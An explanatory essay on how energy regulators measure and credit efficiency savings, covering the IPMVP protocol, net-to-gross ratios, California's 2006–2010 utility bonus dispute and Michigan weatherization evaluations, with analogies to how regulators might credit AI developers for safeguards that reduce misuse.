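# Crediting AI developers for risk reductions: lessons from measuring energy savings

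## Measuring a reduction against what would have happened

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers sometimes announce that a safeguard has cut some kind of harm by a stated percentage. A safeguard is any measure meant to make misuse or accidents less likely or less harmful, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A regulator, an insurer or a court may then have to decide how much of the reduction to credit, that is, to count in the developer's favour. Incident logs record some of the harm that still occurs, in the cases that somebody noticed and reported, but they can't record harm that never happened. Any such percentage therefore depends on an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the safeguard.

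Energy regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades, because many of them oversee programmes that pay for reductions in electricity or gas use. A meter records what customers consume, but not the consumption that thicker insulation prevented. The practice of estimating these savings is called measurement and verification, or M&V. The Efficiency Valuation Organization, the non-profit that owns the most widely used M&V protocol, explains that savings cannot be measured directly because they "represent the absence of consumption or demand". No regulator appears to run a comparable crediting scheme for AI, and applying lessons from energy to AI is an argument by analogy.

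### The savings equation

The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) compares energy use before and after a project and then corrects the comparison. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) gives the rule as:

Savings = baseline-period energy − reporting-period energy ± adjustments

The baseline period comes before the work, and the reporting period comes after it. The baseline should cover a full operating cycle, from the highest energy use to the lowest, and end when the owner committed to the project. Most of the difficulty is in the adjustments. Routine adjustments account for factors that are expected to change, such as weather or production volume. For example, an analyst might fit a model of energy use against outdoor temperature in the baseline period, then feed in the temperatures from the reporting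 period. Non-routine adjustments account for factors that normally stay the same, such as floor area or the number of shifts or occupants.

Suppose an office used 500,000 kWh in the year before it replaced its cooling system and 450,000 kWh in the year after. The bills show a saving of 50,000 kWh. But the second summer was hotter, and the model indicates that the old system would have needed another 20,000 kWh. The firm also filled an empty floor, which would have added 30,000 kWh. The adjusted baseline is then 550,000 kWh and the saving is 100,000 kWh, twice what the bills show. If the second summer had been mild and a floor had emptied, adjustments of the same size would have lowered the baseline to 450,000 kWh, leaving no saving.

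The same arithmetic can be applied to AI. Suppose a chatbot's log held 200 cases of some misuse last year and 180 this year, after a new filter was added and the number of users doubled. If misuse grows in proportion to users, the adjusted baseline is 400 cases and the reduction is 55 percent, rather than the 10 percent shown in the raw log. The weak point is the assumption about how misuse grows. A building engineer can base the adjustment on a model fitted to past bills and weather records, but a developer that released a more capable model halfway through the year, or began looking harder for misuse, may not have good data for the non-routine adjustments it needs.

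Where the protocol calls for judgement, the Efficiency Valuation Organization wants savings estimated "such that they are not overstated", with more caution the more a figure relies on estimates rather than measurements. It also wants M&V to cost little relative to the value of the savings, so following the protocol does not guarantee the most accurate figure possible. A verified saving covers only the period in which it was verified, so projecting last year's saving into next year departs from the protocol.

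### Where the protocol came from

The need for common rules arose from contracts that went wrong. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American energy service companies began installing efficient equipment at no up-front cost to the customer, in return for a share of the savings on the energy bill. Coleman, Earni and colleagues (2020), in *M&V in ESPC*, describe two faults in this arrangement. The companies carried the risk of energy prices, which fell in the late 1980s, so many deals earned less than expected. They also carried the risk that a customer would add staff, lengthen opening hours or make more of its product, which would raise the bill however well the equipment worked. Customers could also neglect the equipment. Enough disputes ended in court to damage the industry's credibility.

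By the mid-1990s the partners in such projects often could not agree on a measurement plan, according to the Efficiency Valuation Organization's *Measurement and Verification of Energy and Water Savings*. A North American protocol followed in 1996, with support from the US Department of Energy, and the first international edition came out in 1997. It offers four ways to determine a saving:

- Option A measures only the key parameter of the new equipment, such as the power a lamp draws, and estimates the rest.
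- Option B measures every relevant parameter, so for lamps it would include the hours of use.
- Option C takes the meter for the whole building.
- Option D uses a computer simulation, calibrated to real data, where the measurements are missing or unreliable.

The choice of option also determines which risks the contractor bears. Option C exposes the contractor to everything that happens in the building. Option A removes that exposure, and in its early form it removed nearly every other risk too, because the parties often relied on one measurement taken when the work was finished and treated the saving as constant for the rest of the contract. US federal guidelines of 2000 even allowed the parties to contracts for lighting, chillers and water-saving plumbing to agree on a value for every variable without measuring anything. Some federal agencies stopped signing such contracts for years. Coleman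 and colleagues interviewed long-standing programme leaders at four of these agencies, and two of them raised doubts about M&V and the savings guarantees.

The rules then tightened. The 2008 guidelines required measuring the key parameter before and after the work, and the 2015 edition made yearly measurement the default. *M&V Guidelines* (Rockwell, Walker and Voss, 2024) is version 5.0 of the series. Option A's share of federal efficiency measures fell from 75 percent in 1999–2008 to 64 percent in 2016–2019, while the share under Options B and C rose from 18 to 35 percent. Across 185 active projects, reported savings were 108 percent of the guaranteed amount. Coleman and colleagues take this as a sign that rigour paid off. The evidence is fairly weak, because contractors report the figures themselves and can easily beat a low guarantee.

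For AI, the closest thing to Option A is a test in which hired attackers try to get past a filter. The test measures one parameter, the share of attempts the filter stops, but the number and skill of real attackers still have to be estimated. A working draft of the Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Core Concepts* classes results from equipment tests done away from the site as estimates, no matter how careful the test. By that standard, the share stopped in a test before a model's release would also be an estimate, and only data from the model in use would count as measurement.

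### Gross and net reductions

The savings equation can show that a new boiler cut a building's gas use, but not that a rebate caused the owner to buy the boiler. The parties to a private contract seldom need to know whether it did. People running a programme that spends public money, or money from other customers' bills, do need to know, and they have to go beyond project measurement to programme evaluation to find out.

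*Estimating Net Savings* (Violette and Rathbun, 2017) defines the gross reduction as the difference in energy use with and without the efficient equipment, and the net reduction as the difference with and without the programme. If a town pays 100 similar households to insulate their lofts, the gross reduction is the fall in heating energy across all 100. If 40 of them would have insulated that year anyway, the net reduction is the fall across the other 60.

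Both quantities need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, to measure the reduction against. In its guide to evaluating efficiency programmes, the U.S. Department of Energy (2013) discusses three common baselines, which are existing conditions, the legal minimum, and common practice in the market. These can give very different savings for the same purchase. Suppose a household replaces an old refrigerator that uses 900 kWh a year with a new one that uses 350. The saving is 550 kWh against the old machine, 150 if the least efficient refrigerator still legal to sell uses 500, and 50 if most buyers now choose models that use 400. A common-practice baseline already excludes some of the savings that the rebate did not cause, so an evaluator who uses one and then subtracts free riders in full may subtract some of them twice.

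Free-ridership is credit for action people would have taken anyway. For example, a shopper who has already chosen an efficient washing machine may find a rebate form at the till. Violette and Rathbun distinguish total, partial and deferred free riders. Without the rebate, total free riders would have bought the same machine at the same time, partial ones would have bought a somewhat less efficient model, and deferred ones would have bought the same machine later. Deferral seems likely to matter a good deal for AI. By this reasoning, a developer that would have added a filter six months later anyway should get credit for six months of net reduction.

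Spillover runs the other way. It consists of reductions that a programme causes beyond those it pays for or records. A neighbour watches the insulation crew at work and orders the same job at full price; or the household that took a rebate for insulation later pays for draught-proofing out of its own pocket. Evaluators usually combine free-ridership and spillover in the net-to-gross ratio, with each term a share of the gross reduction:

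Net-to-gross ratio = 1 − free-ridership + spillover

Violette and Rathbun add a further term for market effects, such as shops changing what they stock, where spillover does not already include them.

These shares are hard to estimate because the obvious comparison, between people who join a programme and people who do not, is biased. If participants are keener on saving energy, they would have saved more anyway, and the comparison overstates the programme's effect. If they joined because they could not otherwise afford the equipment, the comparison can understate it. Spillover also biases the result, because the neighbour who copied the insulation is counted in the untreated group. Comparing users who switch on an optional AI safety setting with users who leave it off would raise the same problems. Random assignment avoids the selection problem where it is feasible. Otherwise, evaluators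 use surveys, sales data, expert panels or a ratio fixed by agreement.

The remaining terms concern how much of a predicted reduction is achieved in use. A deemed value is a fixed reduction per item, set in advance, much as an employer pays a flat rate per mile without checking fuel receipts. The realization rate is the measured reduction divided by the predicted one. If insulation is predicted to save 1,000 kWh and saves 700, the rate is 0.7. Rebound is extra use that follows because an activity has become cheaper or safer, as when a family with a lower heating bill turns the thermostat up from 18 to 20 degrees. The family benefits from a warmer home, but the measured energy saving is smaller.

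Persistence is how long a reduction lasts. A programmable thermostat may run for fifteen years, but if the household overrides the programme in the first winter, the saving ends then. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Energy Efficiency Policy Manual* (2020) lets utilities assume, until better evidence is available, that half the saving continues after equipment reaches the end of its expected life.

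Practice varies more than the definitions suggest. ACEEE, an American research group on energy efficiency, found that nearly a quarter of US states reported only gross savings, and that many others, probably a majority, reported net savings using a fairly simple method, often a preset ratio. The *Net Savings Scoping Paper* (2010) from NEEP, a regional efficiency partnership in the north-eastern United States, notes that evaluators sometimes include rebound and realization rates in the net figure and sometimes in an adjusted gross figure. Violette and Rathbun call the definition of net savings "an unsettled topic". They also note that evaluators almost always subtract free riders but add spillover less consistently, which lowers the net figure.

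### One thousand lamps

A small example shows how much these choices change a result. A programme pays for 1,000 efficient lamps, each with a deemed saving of 40 kWh a year. Inspectors find that customers have installed 750 of them and left the rest in cupboards. Evaluators estimate the net-to-gross ratio at 0.6.

| Quantity | Calculation | kWh per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed saving on all lamps paid for | 1,000 × 40 | 40,000 |
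| Gross saving on lamps installed | 750 × 40 | 30,000 |
| Net saving | 30,000 × 0.6 | 18,000 |

The programme can report savings of 40,000 kWh and an evaluator 18,000 kWh without either making an arithmetic error. The ratio of 0.6 might come from free-ridership of 50 percent and spillover of 10 percent. A regulator that deducts free riders but ignores spillover would use a ratio of 0.5 and credit 15,000 kWh.

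The figures in this example are estimates, since nobody has measured a lamp. If the 40 kWh assumes three hours of use a day and households average two, every figure in the table falls by a third and the net saving is 12,000 kWh. How long the saving lasts matters at least as much. At 18,000 kWh a year, lamps that last ten years save 180,000 kWh. But if shops stop selling inefficient lamps after four years, nearly everyone would be using efficient ones by then anyway, and the total saving is closer to 72,000 kWh.

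An evaluator can also make the same deduction twice. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the realization rate mainly as evaluated gross savings divided by claimed gross savings, and says it can reflect differences in the number of items installed. Here the rate is 30,000 divided by 40,000, or 0.75. The CPUC manual lists the installation rate and the gross realization rate as separate factors. An evaluator who deducts the missing lamps in both factors gets a net saving of 13,500 kWh, which is too low.

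It also matters who produced a figure, and when. In the Department of Energy's glossary, whoever runs a programme reports projected savings beforehand (an ex ante estimate) and claimed savings afterwards, while an independent evaluator reports evaluated savings after the fact (ex post). By these definitions, a percentage in an AI developer's own announcement is at best a claimed figure. It may still be correct, but the developer chose the inputs and stands to gain from a high number. *Lessons for Designing Counterfactuals in Performance Incentive Mechanisms* (Orvis, 2016) describes a dispute over inputs of this kind when California tied utility bonuses to savings.

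### What credit could mean for an AI developer

In energy, credit usually means money or progress towards a savings target. For an AI developer, it could mean that a regulator requires fewer audits or less frequent reports, or permits the release of a model it would otherwise hold back. A court might accept the safeguard as part of a legal defence after someone has been harmed. An insurer might lower the developer's premium, or a consumer-protection agency might leave a public claim such as "60 percent fewer incidents" unchallenged.

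These uses need different numbers. An insurer pricing a building with fire sprinklers cares whether they work and has little reason to ask if the owner would have installed them without a subsidy. The government that paid the subsidy does need to ask, so free-ridership is a large deduction in its calculation, though close to irrelevant in the insurer's. The same question arises when an AI developer builds a filter to protect its reputation and later asks for lighter duties because of it.

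A reduction also differs from the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place. If one developer cuts a harm that would have struck 1,000 people by 90 percent, 100 people are still harmed. If another cuts a harm that would have struck 50 people by 10 percent, 45 are still harmed. The first developer has prevented far more harm, but its product is still more dangerous. Someone rewarding effort and someone deciding which products may be sold could reasonably rank the two in opposite orders.

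The measured reduction also depends on where evaluators draw the boundary of what they count. Energy evaluators call it leakage when, for example, a programme pays for equipment that ends up installed outside its territory. The AI counterpart is displacement, where a user refused by one chatbot may get the same help from another. The first developer then records a real fall in misuse, but the number of victims stays the same. Evaluators also have to choose whether to compare a model with the same model without its safeguards or with what competitors' models already make possible. The term marginal risk is based on the second comparison.

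Some errors in crediting a reduction are harder to correct than others. If a utility is paid for saving 40,000 kWh and the true net figure is 18,000, its customers have overpaid, but the regulator can recover the money or cut the next payment. Similarly, an insurer can change a premium at the next renewal, and a company can withdraw an advertisement. But if a developer releases a model because of an inflated figure, the resulting harm may be irreversible. The release itself is also irreversible if the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy.

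## California's bonuses for utilities, 2006 to 2010

In 2007 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) began offering the state's four large investor-owned utilities a bonus for helping their customers use less energy. The size of the bonus was to depend on savings measured after the programmes had run. By 2010 the measured savings had turned out to be far below the utilities' claims, but the commission decided to pay bonuses based on the original estimates. It set out its reasons, and the objections to them, in its *Decision Regarding the Risk/Reward Incentive Mechanism Earnings True-Up for 2006-2008* (2010).

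The bonus was meant to get utility managers to focus on energy efficiency. A utility earns a return on the power stations and lines it builds, but normally earns nothing when customers insulate their homes. Customers paid about $2.1 billion through their bills for the 2006–2008 efficiency programmes. *Raising the Stakes for Energy Efficiency* (Chandrashekeran, Zuckerman and Deason, 2014) describes interviews in which utility staff said that senior managers had shown little interest before, but began asking for frequent updates once a bonus was at stake.

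### From savings to a bonus

Each utility had goals for electricity, for peak demand (the most power its customers draw at one time) and for gas, depending on what it sold. Evaluators compared its savings with these goals. They also worked out the net benefits, which are roughly the cost of the energy supply that the programmes made unnecessary, minus the cost of the programmes. Shareholders received a percentage of the net benefits and customers kept the rest. The CPUC's *2006-2008 Energy Division Scenario Analysis Report* (2010) gives the percentages:

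| Savings compared with the goals | Result for the utility |
|---|---|
| At least 100% on average, and at least 95% on each goal | 12% of net benefits |
| At least 85% on average, and at least 80% on each goal | 9% of net benefits |
| Below that, but above 65% on each goal | Nothing |
| 65% or less on any goal | Penalty |

A utility whose programmes produced $500 million of net benefits would earn $45 million at the lower rate and $60 million at the higher one. In the penalty range, a utility owed 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour, 45 cents for each therm of gas and $25 for each kilowatt by which it missed its goals. If its programmes cost more than they were worth, it owed either this penalty or the net loss, whichever was larger. The four utilities together could gain or lose at most $450 million.

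The programmes ran for three years, and the utilities could claim two interim payments before the end, based on ex ante estimates of how much energy each lamp or appliance saved. A final payment would then adjust the total to match the ex post evaluation. The CPUC at first held back 30 percent of each interim payment in case the estimates proved too high, and raised the holdback to 35 percent in January 2008. Under the revised rules, a utility could keep its interim payments even if the evaluation found lower savings than estimated, unless those savings fell into the penalty range.

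The first payment already departed from the plan because the staff's check on installations was late. In December 2008 the commission paid $82 million based on the utilities' own figures and held back 65 percent. A second payment a year later brought the total to $143.7 million.

### How $394 million became minus $45 million

The commission's staff published their final evaluation in July 2010, after spending $97 million and answering about 1,700 comments. The utilities had reported electricity savings equal to 151 percent of the goals for 2006–2008, but the staff found 62 percent, according to the CPUC. For peak demand, the utilities reported 122 percent and the staff found 55 percent.

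The staff also recalculated the bonus several times, replacing the utilities' assumptions a few at a time. The table shows the main steps, taken from the CPUC staff scenarios. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

| Assumptions used | Electricity saved per year (GWh) | Net benefits ($ million) | Bonus ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utilities' own | 9,999 | 3,902 | 394 |
| Same, with installations checked | 7,917 | 2,948 | 308 |
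| Evaluated savings per item, with no deduction for free riders | 6,489 | 1,988 | 179 |
| Evaluated savings per item and evaluated net-to-gross ratios | 4,093 | 592 | −45 |

The commission itself compared $307 million with minus $45 million. The $307 million already excluded items that customers had not installed, so the full gap between the utilities' claims and minus $45 million was larger. The third row uses lower savings per item than the utilities did, but it also drops their deduction for free riders, which raises the total. The difference between the second and third rows therefore understates the correction to savings per item.

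The net total of minus $45 million combines bonuses of $30 million for three utilities with a $75 million refund from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which fell into the penalty range. The other three would have kept their interim payments, so the utilities as a group would still have held about $69 million.

Most of the gap came from one product, the compact fluorescent lamp. Indoor lighting accounted for more than half of the evaluated electricity savings. The utilities paid manufacturers and distributors to lower the retail price, and Californians bought tens of millions of discounted lamps. Any error in the assumptions about a lamp was multiplied by that number, and the evaluators revised nearly all of those assumptions.

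One revision concerned lamps that customers had bought but not yet installed. PG&E replied that, according to the staff's own lighting study, customers might install 97 percent of the household lamps within two years of the programme's end. If so, much of this saving was only delayed, and the CPUC let the utilities claim it later.

The evaluators also cut their estimate of how long people used each lamp by 20 percent. Chandrashekeran and colleagues estimated that this change alone reduced net savings by about 331 GWh and bonuses by tens of millions of dollars. Another correction accounted for efficient lamps giving off less heat, which means a home needs more gas in winter and less air conditioning in summer. This correction lowered the gross gas savings from 132 to 105 million therms and raised the gross savings in peak demand from 1,042 to 1,170 megawatts.

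The net-to-gross ratio was the most contested number. California's version subtracted free riders but did not count spillover. Estimates of free-ridership for lamps sold in grocery stores ranged from 19 to 89 percent depending on the method, so the programme might have caused anywhere from 11 to 81 of every 100 discounted sales. The evaluators also lacked good data on how many households used these lamps before the programmes began. The last two rows of the table imply a ratio of about 0.63 across all the programmes.

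Applying that ratio reduced the electricity savings by 37 percent but the net benefits by 70 percent. Net benefits fell further because a utility's spending on a programme stays the same when an evaluator lowers the savings. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and saves energy worth $200 million. If an evaluator lowers the savings by 37 percent, to $126 million, the net benefit falls from $100 million to $26 million. A bonus based on net benefits is therefore much more sensitive to measurement error than a bonus paid per kilowatt-hour saved.

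### Why small errors were expensive

The thresholds made this sensitivity worse. When it adopted the scheme, the commission expected the four utilities to earn about $176 million if they reached 85 percent of their goals, but they would have earned nothing at 84 percent.

The same correction could also affect two utilities very differently. Checking installations cut PG&E's electricity savings by a quarter but its bonus by only 1 percent, because its original claim would have earned $244 million without the $180 million cap. Southern California Edison lost 16 percent of its savings and 43 percent of its bonus, because it also dropped from the 12 percent rate to the 9 percent rate.

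PG&E faced a penalty, a $75 million refund, over an even smaller margin. By the staff's final count, it had met 63 percent of its 936-megawatt peak-demand goal, about 20 megawatts short of the 65 percent threshold. The formula gave utilities credit for only half of the savings from their earlier work in support of stricter building and appliance standards. With full credit, which the commission had already decided to give towards its 2010–2012 goals, PG&E would have cleared the threshold. San Diego Gas & Electric was in the penalty range if evaluators ignored the heat from lamps, but including that heat put it just outside.

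The thresholds themselves were open to argument. In the staff spreadsheet, any utility above 65 percent on every goal earned 9 percent, which is looser than the 85 percent test in the rules. Under that stricter test, the three utilities that avoided the penalty would have earned nothing from the final calculation.

The free-ridership estimates varied so widely that evaluators could not reliably distinguish 63 percent from 66. Chandrashekeran and colleagues conclude that the differences in payment did not reflect meaningful differences in performance. They also point out that the final evaluation arrived after the programmes had ended, when a utility could raise its bonus only by disputing the numbers. The utilities did dispute them, citing small samples, missing documentation and too little time for review. Their objections may have been sincere, but the utilities also had hundreds of millions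 of dollars at stake.

### Who should bear the risk of a wrong estimate

As early as 2007, the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, a customer advocacy office within the commission, warned that paying bonuses on savings estimates that were not corrected afterwards "creates a perverse incentive for utility managers to promote exaggerated savings assumptions". Utilities propose many of the assumptions in their own plans, so if nobody corrects them later, a utility gains from every optimistic assumption that survives review.

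The commission had accepted this argument and refused a request from the utilities to drop the corrections. In December 2010 it changed its mind and found the scheme unfair, because the result rested on "assumptions the utilities cannot be reasonably expected to anticipate". It reasoned that even when new information appeared, the utilities had too little time to act on it. A study showing lower net-to-gross ratios for lighting became final in October 2007, with little more than a year of the programmes left, and PG&E had to commit its lighting money at least 120 days before the lamps reached the shops. The commission admitted that it had not foreseen the outcome either, since it had thought a 30 percent holdback would be enough.

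It also noted that analysts had derived the goals from studies done in 2002–2004, when fewer people bought efficient lamps. As the lamps became normal purchases, the net-to-gross ratio fell and the utilities got credit for less, but the goals did not change. In the extreme case, a utility would have to meet a goal with savings for which it could no longer get any credit.

In response to the danger of exaggeration, the commission said that it had reviewed the utilities' plans in public before approving them, and that anyone could have challenged the assumptions then. This answer is fairly weak because people had challenged them. TURN, a consumer group, pointed out that concerns about the ratios went back years. When the commission approved the programmes in 2005, it warned that the savings might fall short because of the ratios and said it would correct them afterwards.

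Edison's case is another argument against the ruling. Edison had lowered some of its estimates during the programmes in response to new evidence, while the other three utilities had not changed theirs. A bonus based on reported ex ante figures would have paid Edison less for being more careful. The commission therefore restored Edison's original, higher numbers. That was fair to Edison, but it left no utility with a financial reason to correct an estimate downwards.

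The argument about foresight is stronger for some revisions than for others. A utility can hardly know in advance how many hours a day customers will leave a lamp on, but it chooses how much of its budget to put into a product that customers may already be buying without help. If the utility doesn't bear the risk of a wrong estimate, its customers do, and they had even less chance to foresee the revisions.

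Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the bonus. The commission had promised that it would both motivate managers and give them a share of what customers gained. To motivate managers, it makes sense to tie the bonus to things they can control, such as the number of lamps installed. But a bonus that gives them a share has to depend on how much customers actually gained, including the part due to luck.

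### The award and its aftermath

Under the final formula, utilities earned a flat 7 percent of net benefits, calculated using the ex ante values for savings per item and free-ridership and counting only items that evaluators had verified as installed. The bonuses totaled $211.9 million, of which $68.2 million was still owed. The lower rate was meant to compensate customers for taking on more risk, and the CPUC called the choice of 7 percent a matter of judgement.

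Cutting the rate from 9 percent to 7 offset only a small part of the difference between the two estimates of net benefits. The ex ante values, with installations checked, gave net benefits of about $2.9 billion, five times the staff's evaluated figure of $592 million, but the lower rate reduced a payment by less than a quarter. The utilities received about 36 percent of the net benefits the staff estimated. The utilities and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought that estimate was too low, and the share would be smaller on their figures.

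The CPUC adopted the award by three votes to two, with Commissioners Dian Grueneich and Nancy Ryan dissenting. According to a statement from the Division of Ratepayer Advocates in the San Francisco Bay Guardian's *PG&E granted cash reward, green light on power plant*, an administrative law judge had found that the utilities should receive no further bonuses and pay no penalties. The division wanted PG&E to return $74.9 million and pay a $1.3 million penalty.

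The commission said it would still use the evaluated figures to update its savings estimates when working out how much power supply the state needed, because overestimating savings there could leave California short of electricity. It therefore accepted different savings figures for paying the utilities and planning the grid.

In 2015 the commission granted a rehearing of all three payment decisions, the first of which consumer advocates had challenged in February 2009. The CPUC's *R.09-01-019 RRIM Rehearing* (2016) shows that utilities were still asking staff for the 2010 spreadsheets in March 2016. Edison settled with TURN and the ratepayer advocates, and the commission approved the settlement in its *Decision Adopting Settlement Agreement*. PG&E, whose share of the awards was $104.1 million, settled with the same groups, according to the CPUC. The CPUC's *Resolution E-4807* (2016) includes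 a $5.8 million deduction for 2006–2008 from one utility's later award, apparently PG&E's.

For 2010–2012 the commission mostly paid utilities a percentage of approved programme spending, which avoided the measurement dispute because it hardly rewarded savings. In September 2013 it adopted a replacement, the Efficiency Savings and Performance Incentive, which went back to ex post evaluation for its main component. According to Chandrashekeran and colleagues, the new bonus has no penalties or sharp thresholds, and it depends on the energy saved over the life of the equipment instead of on net benefits. It also includes a payment for following the commission's procedures for reviewing ex ante estimates. Measurement errors still change the payment, but a small error now changes it only slightly.

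### Who runs the evaluation

Part of the conflict came from a change in who hired the evaluators. For the 2004–2005 programmes, the utilities hired the evaluation contractors and commission staff approved the plans. For 2006–2008, the staff hired and managed the contractors. Chandrashekeran and colleagues found deep mistrust on both sides. Some people at the commission thought the utilities inflated their savings, and some at the utilities thought the staff had designed the evaluation to keep bonuses low.

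The economists Noah Kaufman and Karen Palmer argued in 2012 that utilities are likely to overstate their results when a bonus depends on them, and that independent evaluation helps prevent overpayment. California's figures are consistent with such an effect. Evaluators hired by the utilities confirmed about 61 percent of the electricity savings reported for 2004–2005, according to the CPUC staff's compilation, while evaluators hired by the staff confirmed about 41 percent for 2006–2008.

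The comparison can't isolate the effect of the evaluator, because the lamp market was changing over the same years. But evaluators chosen by the utilities rejected more than a third of the claimed savings, so they didn't approve claims automatically. Of 18 American states with bonuses for utilities, nine left evaluation to the utilities. After 2008 the CPUC kept the final say over methods but gave the utilities more chances to comment during the process, and people involved told Chandrashekeran and colleagues that this reduced the conflict.

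### How regulators build a deemed value

The ex ante figures in this dispute came largely from the 2005 edition of a state database of deemed values. Analysts build such values from engineering calculations and evaluations of earlier programmes. For example, replacing a 60-watt bulb with a 14-watt one saves 46 watts, or 46 kWh a year if the lamp is on for 1,000 hours. The analyst then adjusts for heating and cooling, sets an expected lifetime and applies a net-to-gross ratio.

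Each step needs an assumption about people as well as equipment. Suppose lamps in businesses burn for 4,000 hours a year and each saves 184 kWh. The average saving is about 60 kWh if 10 of every 100 discounted lamps go to businesses, and about 53 kWh if only 5 do. Shops that sell discounted lamps don't record where buyers will use them, and the division between homes and businesses was among the points the parties in California disputed most.

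Regulators still use deemed values because measuring savings is expensive and slow. Nobody can put a meter on tens of millions of lamps. Even California's sample-based evaluation cost nearly 5 percent as much as the programmes themselves, and its results came too late to improve them. With a fixed value, a utility also knows in advance what a measure is worth, which makes planning easier and leaves less to argue about at the end.

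In 2005 the commission had adopted a sensible policy of measuring savings per item after the fact, except where the values fixed in advance were well established and outside factors had little influence on the savings, as it recalled in 2010. Discounted lamps didn't qualify for the exception, because their savings depended on a market that was changing quickly. The bonus also encouraged the utilities to do more of whatever looked best on the fixed values. The commission later acknowledged that most of the savings in 2006–2009 came from basic compact fluorescent lamps, and called this an unintended consequence.

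France relies more heavily on deemed values. Since 2006 it has required energy suppliers to collect energy savings certificates, mostly by paying for work in homes and businesses. For each standard type of work, such as insulating a loft, the government sets a figure in kilowatt-hours for the savings over the improvement's whole life. In 2024 the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, criticised the scheme as complex and costly, with uncertain results. Suppliers can buy and sell certificates, which makes errors harder to undo. California could deduct a correction from a utility's next bonus, but cancelling a French certificate could punish a buyer who had no part in the original estimate.

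### What a fixed credit for an AI safeguard would need

A regulator could publish a similar list for AI, with a fixed credit for, say, a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. It would first have to define what counts as installing the filter. A developer might run it in its own chatbot but not for businesses that build products on the same model, much as a customer might leave a lamp in a cupboard. The credit could depend on the share of traffic that passes through the filter, verified from the developer's logs.

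The rule would also have to specify the baseline and set a fixed deduction for free-ridership. Both would need a review date, because an unusual safeguard may become standard within a year.

California's 2005 test, applied to the size of a risk reduction, is whether the value is well established and whether outside factors matter much. Few safeguards against deliberate misuse seem likely to pass. A lamp saves the same 46 watts whoever switches it on, but people try to get around a filter, and once someone publishes a method that works, the filter may stop far less than it did in testing. Safeguards against accidents might be better candidates, because nobody is working to defeat them. In either case, the credit should apply only to the kinds of model and user for which somebody has measured the effect, and it should lapse when the developer releases a substantially different model.

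Safeguards also overlap. Suppose two filters each stop half of all harmful requests. Adding their credits would suggest that together they stop all of them, but they stop 75 percent if they work independently and only 50 percent if they catch the same requests. A list that credits each safeguard separately would need a rule for combinations. Otherwise, developers could collect credit by adding cheap filters that do nearly the same thing.

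Finally, before granting any credit, the regulator would have to decide whether a later correction applies to credit already granted or only to future credit. If it applies only to future credit, developers can plan, but the public bears the consequences of any early overestimate. If it applies to past credit, the regulator needs something it can still take back, such as a lighter audit schedule or money held in reserve.

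## Home weatherization in Michigan and Illinois

California's utilities credited each discounted lamp with a fixed average saving. Averages work less well for insulation, because the saving depends heavily on the house, and many programmes therefore use a computer model to predict it for each house. Regulators often accept such predictions. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) cites a survey in which regulators in 81 percent of US states with significant efficiency programmes measured savings with engineering estimates made in advance.

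Two groups of researchers have compared these predictions with energy bills in the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home efficiency programme in the United States. Since 1976 it has paid for insulation, new furnaces and similar work for more than seven million low-income households. Households saved about 31 percent as much energy as predicted in Michigan and about 51 percent as much in Illinois.

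### How a model predicts a house's savings

An auditor first visits the house and records its size, the insulation in its walls and attic, its windows and furnace, and how much air leaks through gaps. A computer program combines this with the local climate to estimate how much fuel the house burns in a year, and how much it would burn after each possible improvement. The difference is the predicted saving. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, give the basic relation for heating:

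Heat needed = H × (balance temperature − outdoor temperature)

The balance temperature is the outdoor temperature below which the heating has to come on. H is the energy the house needs for each degree below that temperature, and H falls when a contractor adds insulation or fits a better furnace.

Suppose a winter adds up to 6,000 degree-days, where a day 20 degrees below the balance temperature counts as 20. If H is 0.015 MMBtu per degree-day, the house needs 90 MMBtu for the winter. (An MMBtu is a million British thermal units, or about 293 kWh.) If insulation would lower H to 0.010, the house would need 60 MMBtu, so the predicted saving is 30 MMBtu. But if the walls already contained some insulation that the auditor missed, H might have been only 0.0125 before the work. The house would then have needed 75 MMBtu, and the same work would save 15 MMBtu, half the predicted amount.

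The programme also uses the predictions to decide what work to do. In Illinois, the software picks the improvement with the largest predicted saving per dollar, recalculates the house as if that work were done, and picks the next. It stops when the money runs out or when no remaining improvement would repay its cost. This probably makes overestimates more common among the work that gets done. If the model overstates the savings from work on the walls in one house and on the windows in another, the programme will tend to pay for the walls in the first and the windows in the second.

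Past energy bills would reveal some of these errors, but the Illinois model did not use them. For homes that used little energy, it overestimated consumption before weatherization by a factor of up to 5.5.

### Why researchers randomised encouragement

Comparing homes that took part with homes that did not would have had the selection problem described earlier. Local agencies gave priority to households with elderly or disabled residents, children or high energy costs. A family might also push harder for help when it was expecting a baby or someone had lost a job and would be home all day. Either change would raise the family's energy use and hide some of the saving.

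Assigning weatherization at random would have solved this problem, but the researchers couldn't bar eligible households from a federal programme. Instead, they took a sample of 34,161 Michigan households that appeared to qualify and randomly chose about a quarter to get help with applying. They hired a company that runs door-to-door campaigns to recruit these households. In 2011 and early 2012, its staff made nearly 6,700 initial home visits, more than 9,000 personal phone calls and 23,500 automated calls. They also helped people assemble the paperwork and sometimes drove them to the agency's office.

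Few households accepted, even though the work was free and worth about $5,000. About 6 percent of homes in the encouraged group were weatherized, compared with less than 1 percent in the control group. The campaign cost about $55 per encouraged household, or more than $1,000 for each additional home weatherized.

Fowlie and colleagues compared all the households they had encouraged, including the 94 percent whose homes were never weatherized, with all those they had not. Comparing only the weatherized homes in each group would have brought back the selection problem. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference in energy use should come from the extra 5 percent of homes that were weatherized in the encouraged group. If average use were 1 percent lower in that group, for example, those extra homes must have cut their use by about 20 percent on average (1 percent divided by 0.05).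 The actual estimate was also about 20 percent.

This reasoning assumes that the visits and calls alone did not change anyone's energy use. The researchers tested this on encouraged households that had not had the work done, and found no effect. The estimate applies only to households that took part because of the encouragement. Those that would have applied anyway, or that the encouragement did not persuade, might save more or less.

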